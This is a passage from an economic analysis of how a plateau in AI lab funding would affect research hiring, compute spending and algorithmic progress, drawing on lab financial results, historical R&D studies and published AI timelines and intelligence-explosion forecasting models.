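| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $2.5 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion (November listing) | $1.25 trillion (sought from investors) |

Both adjusted results exclude stock-based pay. At OpenAI, that pay came to $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

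Investors have been eager so far. Anthropic sold its shares above the advertised price range (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*) and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). It had little immediate need for the money, since it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before the listing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Together with the proceeds of the listing, that would cover its operating expenses at the third-quarter rate for more than three years, even with no revenue.

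Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab depend on their parent companies for funding. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest networks of data centres, were expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI capital investment that year. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported that by October the boom had pushed Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, into negative free cash flow, meaning that they were spending more than their businesses brought in. Even these labs therefore now rely partly on their parents' reserves or borrowing.

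Debt is far better suited to buying chips than to hiring people. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of loans for Anthropic's data centres and for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. For the chips, a separate company borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, the lenders have a claim on the machines, and the chip supplier Broadcom covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest protected portion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not protect.

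A research team cannot serve as collateral for a loan, because its members can resign and a lender cannot sell what they know. Epoch AI's conclusion that financing is unlikely to be the near-term limit on computing power therefore does not extend to salaries, which depend on money from customers and shareholders.

### Why spending might level off

As projects grow, investors wait longer to learn whether they paid off. Epoch AI estimates that a lab can buy up to $1 billion of chips in about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $300 billion investment needs new chip factories, which take four to five. Investors have also balked at big leaps in spending. They and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. But building times can shrink. xAI finished its Colossus data centre,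 with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov writes that the cost of the largest AI training system has grown about 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks probably can't happen unless AI has become much more capable. Once spending stops growing, the computing power of these systems grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. It would then take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold growth that Nesov expects between 2022 and 2028.

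AI revenue might also fall short of expectations. Erdil (2025) points out in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom. Erdil expected AI revenue growth to slow too.

Revenue growth has sped up so far. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, calculate that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If it tripled in each of the next two years, it would pass $900 billion by August 2028, which is more than the cost of the system that Nesov doubts anyone will fund in 2030. Nesov's forecast does not rule this out, because it applies only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success.

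Revenue growth has slowed since the spring, though. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, when price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, which Landymore says was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The two companies' combined revenue still grew about 47% in the third quarter. At that pace, it would grow 4.7-fold in a year, as it did in 2025.

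A longer slowdown would be a serious problem for Anthropic because it has already promised to spend so much. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) argues that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. The $895 billion in commitments covers about two decades, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year, only a little more than Anthropic now spends on computing power. But some of its chip leases last only five years, so more of the payments are probably due soon.

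### How the cause of a plateau affects hiring

| What stops spending from growing | Effect on hardware | Effect on research staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders become cautious | Fewer new data centres | Revenue and share sales can still pay for hiring |
| Shareholders stop putting in more money | Slower growth at loss-making labs | Slower hiring at loss-making labs, which also find it harder to pay in shares |
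| Revenue stops growing | Payments on existing contracts continue | One of the first large costs that labs can cut |
| Chips or power run short | Supply sets the limit | Money is available, unless higher chip prices absorb it |
| Data centres take longer to build | Slower growth | Little direct effect |

Late 2026 looks most like a chip shortage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to serve tokens (the units of text that AI models process) is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand seems to be growing about 10-fold. Anthropic spent much of its money bidding for scarce chips, even though a lab that cannot get more chips has, in principle, money left for researchers. In the third quarter, it paid $5.0 billion for expensive short-term chip rentals, about three times its entire pay bill for the quarter.

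A plateau in outside funding alone could also leave room for spending to grow, as long as revenue kept rising. OpenAI's costs, excluding stock-based pay, rose from about $16.8 billion in the second quarter to $20.9 billion in the third, or 24%. If investors had again covered only a $10.1 billion loss, as they did in the second quarter, revenue growth would still have let costs rise 19%. Most of the growth in OpenAI's budget that quarter therefore came from customers, so its total funding would plateau only if revenue levelled off too.

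### Why hiring might stop too

Investors fund a plan that includes both chips and the people who will use them. If they turn down a bigger plan, the lab loses the extra money for both. Whitfill and colleagues therefore reasonably assume that the two slow together in the case of OpenAI, which could not pay for even half of its current spending without investors.

Contracts could make a funding plateau affect staff more than hardware. A lab that has leased chips for five years must keep paying for them or default, but it can stop recruiting at any time. Suppose a lab plans to spend its full income of $80 billion a year, with $60 billion going to leased computing power and $20 billion to everything else, including staff. If its income is 10% lower than planned, it has to save $8 billion. Because the lease payments are fixed, everything else must be cut by 40%.

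Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. According to press reports, it was on course to spend about $99 million on rented computing power and $54 million on wages and other operating costs in 2023, with about $11 million in revenue. It fell behind on its cloud bills, its chief executive left in March 2024, and it laid off about a tenth of its staff the next month. But Stability AI had a cash crisis, which is harsher than a plateau. Staff also made up a larger share of its costs than at Anthropic, so cutting them saved relatively more.

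A funding plateau could also make pay in shares less attractive, because employees accept part of their pay in shares expecting the value to rise. If OpenAI's valuation stopped rising, new recruits would probably want more cash or more shares. Replacing all of the $2.6 billion it paid in shares in the third quarter with cash would have taken about 25% of its revenue. Hiring could therefore become more expensive for OpenAI just as money became scarce. But if every lab had the same problem, researchers would have fewer rival offers, and pay could fall instead.

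### Why labs might protect their researchers

Labs spend much less on staff than on computing power, so shifting a small share of the budget to staff pays for many more people. Suppose a lab has a flat research budget and spends 75% of it on computing power and 25% on staff. Moving 5% of the total budget from computing power to staff cuts spending on computing power by a fifteenth but pays for 20% more people. If the lab makes the same shift in each of three years, its staff grows by 60%.

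The table compares this lab with one that keeps its original split. Pay is constant, chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, and the budget shares serve as the weights in research effort. The last two columns use different values of the elasticity of substitution, σ.

| After three years on a flat budget | Staff | Computing power | Research effort (σ = 1) | Research effort (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
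| Same split throughout | 1.0× | 2.2× | 1.80× | 1.69× |
| 5% of the budget moves to staff each year | 1.6× | 1.8× | 1.72× | 1.72× |

The second lab ends up with many more researchers but about the same research effort, because the gain in people roughly offsets the loss of computing power. The shift makes less sense if people and chips are good substitutes than if they are poor ones, in which case a lab whose chips keep getting cheaper will eventually run short of people to use them. In either case, research effort grows far more slowly than its recent rate of roughly 3-fold a year.

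Even in this example, staff grow by only about 17% a year, which is slow by recent standards. To keep staff growing by 50% a year, the lab would have to spend 84% of its budget on them by the third year. A lab can keep its current researchers for a long time on a flat budget, but it cannot keep expanding its staff.

In 2025, The Information reported OpenAI projections in which growth in spending on R&D compute slowed sharply before 2030. The projections still included around $40 billion of other research spending in 2030, apparently mostly pay. At Anthropic's recent average of about $1.3 million per employee, that would cover some 30,000 people. OpenAI's spending has changed a great deal since then, so the projections are better evidence of what its managers considered sensible in 2025 than of what they would do now.

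If labs had the money, the number of people in the world would not limit their hiring for some years. Headcount estimates from 2025 put annual growth at 2-fold for OpenAI and 2.4-fold for Anthropic. At those rates, the two companies would have about 1.8 million and 2.4 million employees in July 2033, which is comparable to the 2.1 million people Walmart already employs. These projections depend heavily on the growth rate. With 3-fold annual growth, which press reports suggested, Anthropic alone would have 9.4 million employees, more than the entire American technology industry has now.

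Research staff are a more useful test than total staff. If Anthropic has about 1,000 researchers and that number grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, it will have between 15,000 and 110,000 by mid-2033. The lower figure looks achievable for a rich company. The higher one is more than four times the number of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, and other labs would be competing for the same people. Labs could probably find enough people to keep growing through 2033, but they would have to accept less experienced researchers or train new ones.

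### What earlier booms and recessions suggest

The closest test is the American technology boom of the 1990s. In *Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009), Brown, Fazzari and Petersen studied about 1,300 listed high-tech companies from 1990 to 2004. Young companies spent more on R&D when they had more cash flow or sold more shares, but mature companies showed no significant effect. The effect on young companies was large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s R&D boom.

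Brown, Fazzari and Petersen's explanation fits AI labs well. Research produces knowledge that lenders cannot easily seize, so young companies pay for it with profits and new shares, and both are volatile. OpenAI and Anthropic are young and have depended on share sales, while Google and Meta are closer to the study's mature companies. A plateau might therefore hold back hiring more at OpenAI and Anthropic than at Google and Meta. But the companies in the study spent a large part of their research money on wages, whereas an AI lab spends most of its research money on chips and could save a lot by cutting those first.

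American companies' R&D spending levelled off after 2000, even though venture capital, one source of its funding, fell sharply. R&D spending had grown about 9% a year, from about $120 billion in 1994 to about $200 billion in 2000, according to surveys by the US National Science Foundation. It fell about 4% in 2002 and was slightly above its 2000 level by 2004. Venture capital investment fell by about four fifths, from more than $100 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003.

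Research held up partly because companies had saved. *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* (Brown and Petersen, 2011) found that the companies most likely to struggle to raise money used their cash to dampen swings in R&D by about 75% between 1998 and 2002. They had good reason to, since dismissing researchers means losing what they know, and training replacements takes time. Anthropic's reserves are far larger relative to its spending on staff, so it could do the same for years. OpenAI spends its money faster and would have less time to adjust.

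The national total also includes large, profitable companies that needed little outside money, so it probably understates what happened at start-ups, many of which closed. Total AI research effort could likewise hold steady while individual labs shrank, if their researchers moved to Google or Meta.

Companies tend to do less R&D in recessions, even though that is when they would lose the least production by doing it. In *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007), Gadi Barlevy argued that this can happen even without a shortage of credit. Competitors eventually copy or build on an innovation, so its inventor earns most from it early on, and companies prefer to innovate in booms, when those early profits are highest. Methods spread quickly between AI labs, which makes this incentive stronger. If demand for AI levelled off, even a lab with plenty of cash might decide that faster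 research was no longer worth the cost. A shortage of chips would not have this effect, because customers would still want better models.

Access to credit matters too. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012), a study of about 13,000 French companies by Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, found that R&D took a larger share of total investment in bad times at companies that could borrow easily. These companies cut machinery and buildings more than research, as the protected-staff argument predicts. At companies with tight credit, R&D's share fell in bad times and did not rise as much in good ones. The comparison with AI labs is imperfect because chips count as equipment but are also a research tool. A French manufacturer could postpone a new factory without disrupting its laboratory, but an AI lab that postpones a data centre has less computing power for experiments.

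Meta's recent job cuts show that a company can also shrink its research staff while it has plenty of money for hardware. In October 2025, only months after its expensive recruitment drive, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, while it was on course for about $70 billion in capital spending that year. The cuts affected its long-standing research group, FAIR, as well as product and infrastructure teams, but spared the new team that included many of its star recruits. Meta's managers said smaller teams would make decisions faster. They evidently thought some researchers were worth far more than others. A lab facing a plateau might reason the same way, letting headcount fall while protecting the few people who choose its most important experiments.

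## How far would algorithmic progress slow if inputs grew less?

If research effort stopped growing, algorithmic efficiency would still rise roughly 6.5- to 14-fold over the next five years, compared with 243-fold if effort and efficiency both kept tripling every year. The slowdown is milder in most published forecasts because they assume that inputs keep growing, but more slowly, or that AI systems take over much of the research.

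### Five years of slower growth

Suppose that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, and that λ and β both equal 1. The law of motion then reduces to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta R$$

A given research effort therefore adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year, no matter how good the algorithms already are. If A and R both start at 1, θ is ln 3, or about 1.10.

With flat effort, efficiency after t years is 1 + 1.10t, or 6.5 after five years. The annual growth rate falls from 110% in the first year to 20% in the fifth because each year adds the same amount to a larger base. If effort halves at the start and stays there, each year adds half as much and efficiency reaches only 3.7 after five years.

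When effort grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the additions themselves keep growing:

$$A(t) = 1 + \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 1.5}\left(1.5^{t} - 1\right)$$

Efficiency rises 2.4-fold in the first year, 1.9-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the fifth. The yearly gain falls towards 1.5-fold but never drops below it.

The table adds a case in which effort grows 1.2-fold a year, roughly what a lab with a flat budget gets as chips become cheaper. It also shows how many years each gain would have taken at the old pace.

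| Research effort after the change | Gain over five years (λ = β = 1) | Years at the old pace | Gain over five years (λ = β = 0.5) | Years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling each year | 243× | 5.0 | 243× | 5.0 |
| Grows 1.5× a year | 19× | 2.7 | 33× | 3.2 |
| Grows 1.2× a year | 10× | 2.1 | 20× | 2.7 |
| Stays flat | 6.5× | 1.7 | 14× | 2.4 |
| Halves, then stays flat | 3.7× | 1.2 | 8.7× | 2.0 |

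The returns to research are 1 in both halves of the table, but the gains are larger when λ and β are 0.5. Improvements then become harder to find more slowly, so a lab's existing level of effort keeps producing gains for longer. The chess estimate of β, 0.48, favours the right-hand columns, where a flat budget would produce a little under three years' worth of progress in five years.

### How long the adjustment takes

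With flat effort, the growth rate of efficiency after t years is

$$g_A(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 + \beta g_0 t}$$

where g_0 is the growth rate at the start. Starting from 3-fold growth a year, it halves in about 11 months if β is 1 and in about 22 months if β is 0.5. The next halving takes twice as long as the first, and the one after that twice as long again. Progress therefore loses speed quickly at first and then fades very slowly.

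If effort keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, progress settles at a new steady rate. With λ and β at 1, half of the drop in the growth rate happens within about nine months, but 90% takes 3.6 years. With both at 0.5, these times double.

Whitfill and colleagues ignore this adjustment in their forecast of time horizons. They argue that computing power is growing so fast that half of any gap closes within months, and that a slowdown would lengthen this time only slightly. The simplification is fair for a mild slowdown. But once progress is near its new rate, the remaining gap halves every ln 2/(λg_R) years. If λ is 1, that means 8 months when effort triples every year, 20 months when it grows 1.5-fold a year and nearly four years when it grows 1.2-fold. A forecast that ignores the adjustment would therefore overstate how much a severe plateau slows progress at first.

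The start of a slowdown would also be very hard to see. With λ and β at 0.5, if growth in effort dropped to 1.5-fold, the first year's efficiency gain would fall from 3-fold to 2.6-fold. Nobody could detect that change from public data, because Epoch AI's 80% interval for recent progress runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year.

Labs could also hide a slowdown, at least for a while. Epoch AI pointed out in its 2025 work on lead times that a lab whose total compute grows more slowly might still scale its training runs 5-fold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share. Suppose final training runs use a tenth of R&D compute and the total doubles each year. After two years of 5-fold growth, training would take up 62% of the total. The compute left for experiments would have grown only 1.3-fold a year, so the search for new algorithms would slow while released models kept improving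 on schedule.

### A forecast from computing power alone

Whitfill and colleagues start their forecast from two observations. From 2019 to 2025, AI agents' time horizon on software tasks at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months. Over a similar period, OpenAI's computing power for R&D also grew at a steady exponential rate. They reconstructed that computing power from tax filings and Epoch AI's data by converting dollars into calculations.

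They assume that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute. Algorithmic progress follows the law of motion, with experimental compute as its only input. They also assume that training and experimental compute grow in step. If ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%, then

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A) = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_C$$

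The first part of the equation adds the growth rates of hardware and software. The second replaces g_A with its long-run value. Since g_Y and g_C were both constant in the data, ε must have been constant too. If ε stays constant, growth in the time horizon stays proportional to growth in computing power.

If ε is constant and the algorithms stay the same, a plot of time horizon against training compute is a straight line on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which contains models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. The time horizons for Llama came from METR's tasks, though with less care than METR usually takes. For Qwen, Whitfill and colleagues inferred time horizons from other benchmarks.

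A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. Meta had trained its small and large models on the same amount of text, which is not the most efficient use of compute, and correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The corrected estimate of ε was 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two model families and the line seems to flatten for the largest models. The test also does not address the most contested step, which is whether more experimental compute leads to better algorithms. A straight line within a family shows only how training compute affects a model's abilities when algorithms are fixed.

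The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate after that. In this forecast, computing power stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. For month-long tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

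Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. The delays grow further if longer time horizons also require disproportionately more computing power, as the flattening line suggests. In that case, the milestone of week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

### Adding researchers to the forecast

An appendix to the same paper gives researchers a weight of α in research effort and computing power a weight of 1 − α. With r for the returns to research and g_L for the growth of research staff, the equation becomes

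$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left[\left(1 + r(1-\alpha)\right) g_C + r\alpha\, g_L\right]$$

Whitfill and colleagues estimated that halving the growth of computing power alone would cut time-horizon growth by about 45%. They used an r of 0.95, an α of 0.67 and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year.

If growth in staff also halves, because the same investment pays for staff and chips, both terms in the brackets halve and the time horizon grows exactly half as fast, whatever the value of α. Treating the inputs separately matters only if a lab can keep hiring while its supply of chips grows more slowly.

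The 45% is hard to reproduce exactly, because the appendix doesn't give the growth rate of computing power used to calculate it. The value of α is also puzzling. The 0.67 comes from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated it as the weight of computing power, which would leave 0.33 for researchers. The table shows the calculation with both values, assuming that computing power had been growing 4-fold a year, about OpenAI's pace from 2023 to 2025. It also includes a case in which staff grow 2.3-fold, the top of the published range for OpenAI.

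| Weight of researchers | Staff growth per year | Fall in time-horizon growth | Fall in algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.6× | 43% | 30% |
| 0.67 | 2.3× | 39% | 23% |
| 0.33 | 1.6× | 47% | 43% |
| 0.33 | 2.3× | 45% | 39% |

Faster hiring reduces the fall in time-horizon growth by only two to four percentage points. The 2.3-fold figure covers all of OpenAI's employees, so 1.6-fold is the better guess for its researchers.

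The last column matters more here, because bigger training runs also lengthen the time horizon directly. Hiring makes more of a difference when the calculation covers only algorithmic progress. If researchers had a weight of 0.67, halving the growth of computing power would slow algorithmic progress by less than a third. But OpenAI's budget is evidence for the lower weight, and with that weight algorithmic progress would slow by about two fifths even if hiring didn't slow at all.

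### Forecasts in which both inputs slow

Several forecasting models already include a gradual slowdown in the growth of human labour and computing power. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the best-known one, which forecasts milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI system that fully automates coding. The AI Futures Project has explained that the model projects slower growth in both inputs over time. One of the model's developers estimated that experimental compute now grows about 3-fold a year and labour about 2-fold, and that without AGI these rates would slow to about 2-fold and 1.5-fold by 2030.

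If computing power has a weight of two thirds, research effort would then grow 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. That growth rate is 38% lower in log points, which would reduce a 3-fold yearly gain in efficiency to about 2-fold in the long run. So even a forecast without a funding crisis implies a substantial slowdown, unless AI systems make up the shortfall in research effort.

The same developer also simulated stopping the growth of computing power. When growth stopped at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrived in 2039 instead of 2030, making the wait from that date four times as long. When growth stopped at the start of 2029, it arrived in early 2031, and the wait less than doubled. By 2029, most of the growth needed for the milestone had already happened, and progress slowed too gradually to delay the rest much.

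Software progress slowed less than this fourfold delay suggests, because part of the delay came from training runs that no longer grew. The developer attributed about 70% of the growth in research effort to experimental compute, so once that compute stopped growing, software progress would eventually fall to 30% of its old speed. But over the first 12 years it averaged about half its old speed. The law of motion gives a similar result, 47%, when λ and β are 0.5 and efficiency initially triples every year.

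METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, assumes a much sharper slowdown in hiring, with the number of researchers doubling every year until 2029 and then growing only 10% a year. It also assumes that growth in computing power falls from 2.6-fold a year before 2029 to 2-fold in 2030 and 1.25-fold by 2058. These inputs could sustain efficiency gains of about 3.4-fold a year before the slowdown and 2.1-fold just after it. Both figures use the midpoints of Kwa's parameter ranges and assume no help from AI systems.

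Yet Kwa's median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by 2032. As AI takes over more tasks, researchers can concentrate on those that remain, which offsets the slower hiring. Kwa writes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. The wall he describes requires both that growth in people and computing power slows around 2030 and that nobody finds a better architecture or anything new to spend resources on.

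An earlier timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, slowed growth in computing power to 2.35-fold a year and algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year after 2028. In the online discussion *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic called these rates implausible. The person who had implemented them replied that the rates were quick guesses and made little difference to the median forecast, but agreed that the forecast should have a long tail of later dates. The critic described the change as halving the rate of progress. However, if algorithms had been improving 3-fold a year, a drop to 1.5-fold cuts the logarithmic growth rate by 63%. Halving that rate would leave a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

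All these forecasts take the growth of inputs as given. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the AI Futures Model and kept its fixed projection, in which computing power grows by about 180% a year regardless of how well AI is doing. He thinks this projection is reasonable over about two years, barring a market crash. Over longer periods, it leaves out the important possibility that disappointing progress scares off investors and the loss of funding then slows progress further.

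### What a deep cut would do

In July 2026, forecasters using the AI Futures Model estimated that AI would progress about 6 times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power (median estimate, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8). The baseline is a lab whose inputs have stopped growing rather than one still on trend, so the estimate describes the additional slowdown from a severe cut after a plateau has begun.

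A simplified calculation shows why the slowdown is less than tenfold. Suppose that β is 1 and that a tenfold cut in experimental compute reduces research effort by a factor of 2.5, as the model's developers estimate from surveys and interviews with researchers. The lab can then reach the same capabilities by training for five times as long with software that is twice as efficient. But that software is also twice as hard to improve. Since research effort is 2.5 times lower, progress is five times slower, which matches the longer training time.

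This estimate depends on a change the developers describe in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The model now explicitly simulates the leading AI system's training, so a new algorithm improves only the training done after its discovery. The older version in effect also applied every new algorithm to all past training, which made a lab with few chips look more capable than it would be.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies limit the share of their computing power that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by one year. In their example of a lab's current use, the share is 64%, so the cap would cut that lab's computing power for capabilities research by about three quarters. The delay is probably only one year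 because they expect the explosion soon, which leaves less time for the effects of a slowdown to accumulate.

### Gains that need bigger models

The law of motion may understate the effect of a plateau if many algorithmic gains depend on growing training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found. If efficiency at any fixed scale improves 1.5-fold a year, the rate they found at small scale, then freezing the size of training runs would immediately remove about half of measured progress, even before research effort fell.

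Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect is much smaller when labs measure progress every few months at their current scale, as he thinks they do. In his invented example, a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a training run of $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. If training runs grow 4-fold a year, the design's advantage increases by about 17% a year but only 4% over three months. A lab that measured its progress each quarter would therefore count few gains that came from bigger training runs.

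That is a good reason to trust the labs' internal measurements more than comparisons that span a decade. But outsiders have only those comparisons, and Davidson asks the labs to publish the data that would settle the question. A plateau would also leave methods already in use with their full advantage at today's scale. A lab would lose only the further increases in that advantage that larger training runs would have brought.

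### Have the older forecasts held up?

Spending has grown faster than forecast. In 2025, Epoch AI expected growth in computing power to slow soon. It estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. At that rate, the roughly $16 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025 would have grown to $35 billion in 2026, but OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion. The AI Futures Model's mid-2026 update still used the inputs from December 2025, although one of its developers had come to expect more investment than those inputs implied. Longer building times could still eventually slow growth, but the slowdown has started later than Epoch AI expected.

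Time horizons have also grown faster than the trend that Whitfill and colleagues extended. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that the best measured model in January 2026 managed tasks of about five hours, and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024.

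This acceleration fits poorly with the claim that time horizons grow in proportion to computing power, because the time horizon began growing about twice as fast in log points while OpenAI's computing power did not. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that labs were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a low base, and forecasts that the pace will drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. If so, the proportional relationship could still hold over longer periods, but a lab can also speed up progress for a few years by using its computing power differently, which the model does not allow for.

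Part of the change could come from the measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

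Even so, the faster pace changes what a plateau would delay. From a time horizon of 12 hours in early 2026, AI agents would reach month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) in spring 2028 if the horizon doubled every seven months, and in spring 2027 if it grew 10-fold a year. OpenAI projected growth in computing power to slow only from about 2028, so the four-year delay to month-long tasks would mostly disappear, though year-long tasks could still arrive late.

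Performance in real work may be much further behind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap with OpenAI's figure widened between June and October. A 33-fold gap would take a year and a half to close if time horizons grew 10-fold a year, and almost three years at the older pace. If the internal figures are the better guide, AI won't be able to do month-long research tasks until after 2028, late enough that a slowdown in computing power would delay this.

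## Could AI systems supply the research labour that money no longer buys?

A lab whose AI systems do research can add research labour without hiring, because each improvement in its software lets the same chips run more of these systems, or better ones. If that gain is large enough, algorithmic progress no longer depends on money for new staff and chips, so a funding plateau would not slow it. AI systems already did a lot of research work at the leading labs in 2026. Most of the evidence suggests that their help would soften a slowdown but not yet prevent one.

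### How the loop works

Forethought describes a feedback loop with fixed hardware. Researchers find better algorithms, which produce AI systems that are more capable or cheaper to run, and those systems help find further improvements. Diminishing returns counteract this feedback.

Suppose a lab's staff and chips are fixed, and let h be the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency rises 1%. The strength of the loop is then f = r × h, where r is the returns to research. In the law of motion, the growth rate of efficiency changes as follows:

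$$\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt} = -\beta\,(1-f)\,g_A$$

With the same chips and staff, progress slows down if f is below 1, keeps its pace indefinitely if f is exactly 1, and speeds up if f is above 1. For example, when r is 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Progress keeps its pace if this in turn doubles research effort. If effort rises by only 20%, the next doubling of efficiency takes longer.

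Full automation does not guarantee a self-sustaining loop. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this need not follow if ideas get harder to find or another input runs short. If AI did all the research and nothing else limited it, f would equal r, and the loop would sustain itself if r were above 1. But if research labour has a weight of one third in research effort and the supply of experiments is fixed, f is r/3, so r would have to exceed 3. The required r may lie between 1 and 3, since better algorithms can also make experiments cheaper.

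### Does each new model help enough?

Cunningham and colleagues split the strength of the loop into three factors:

$$f = r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A}$$

The second factor is the extra research effort that more capable AI provides, and the third is the extra capability that more efficient algorithms provide. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on this index.

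Across past models, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. If r is 1, the loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which means each point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point, based on a fourfold gain spread over 16 points, which makes f about 0.6. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies from that time had not found a clear productivity gain from AI, but in 2026 Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive.

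Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also applies only to people's own work, which is one part of research. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, making everyone four times as productive raises that effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on r, and the evidence on AI supports values of r from 0.7 to 2.4. The threshold is 22% per point if r is 0.7 and about 6% if r is 2.4. If the fourfold gain is taken at face value and r is above about 1.8, the loop already sustains itself.

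The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which the technology changed quickly. The latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did, because an assistant that can finish a whole task is far more useful than one that suggests a few lines of code. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

### More tasks and cheaper work

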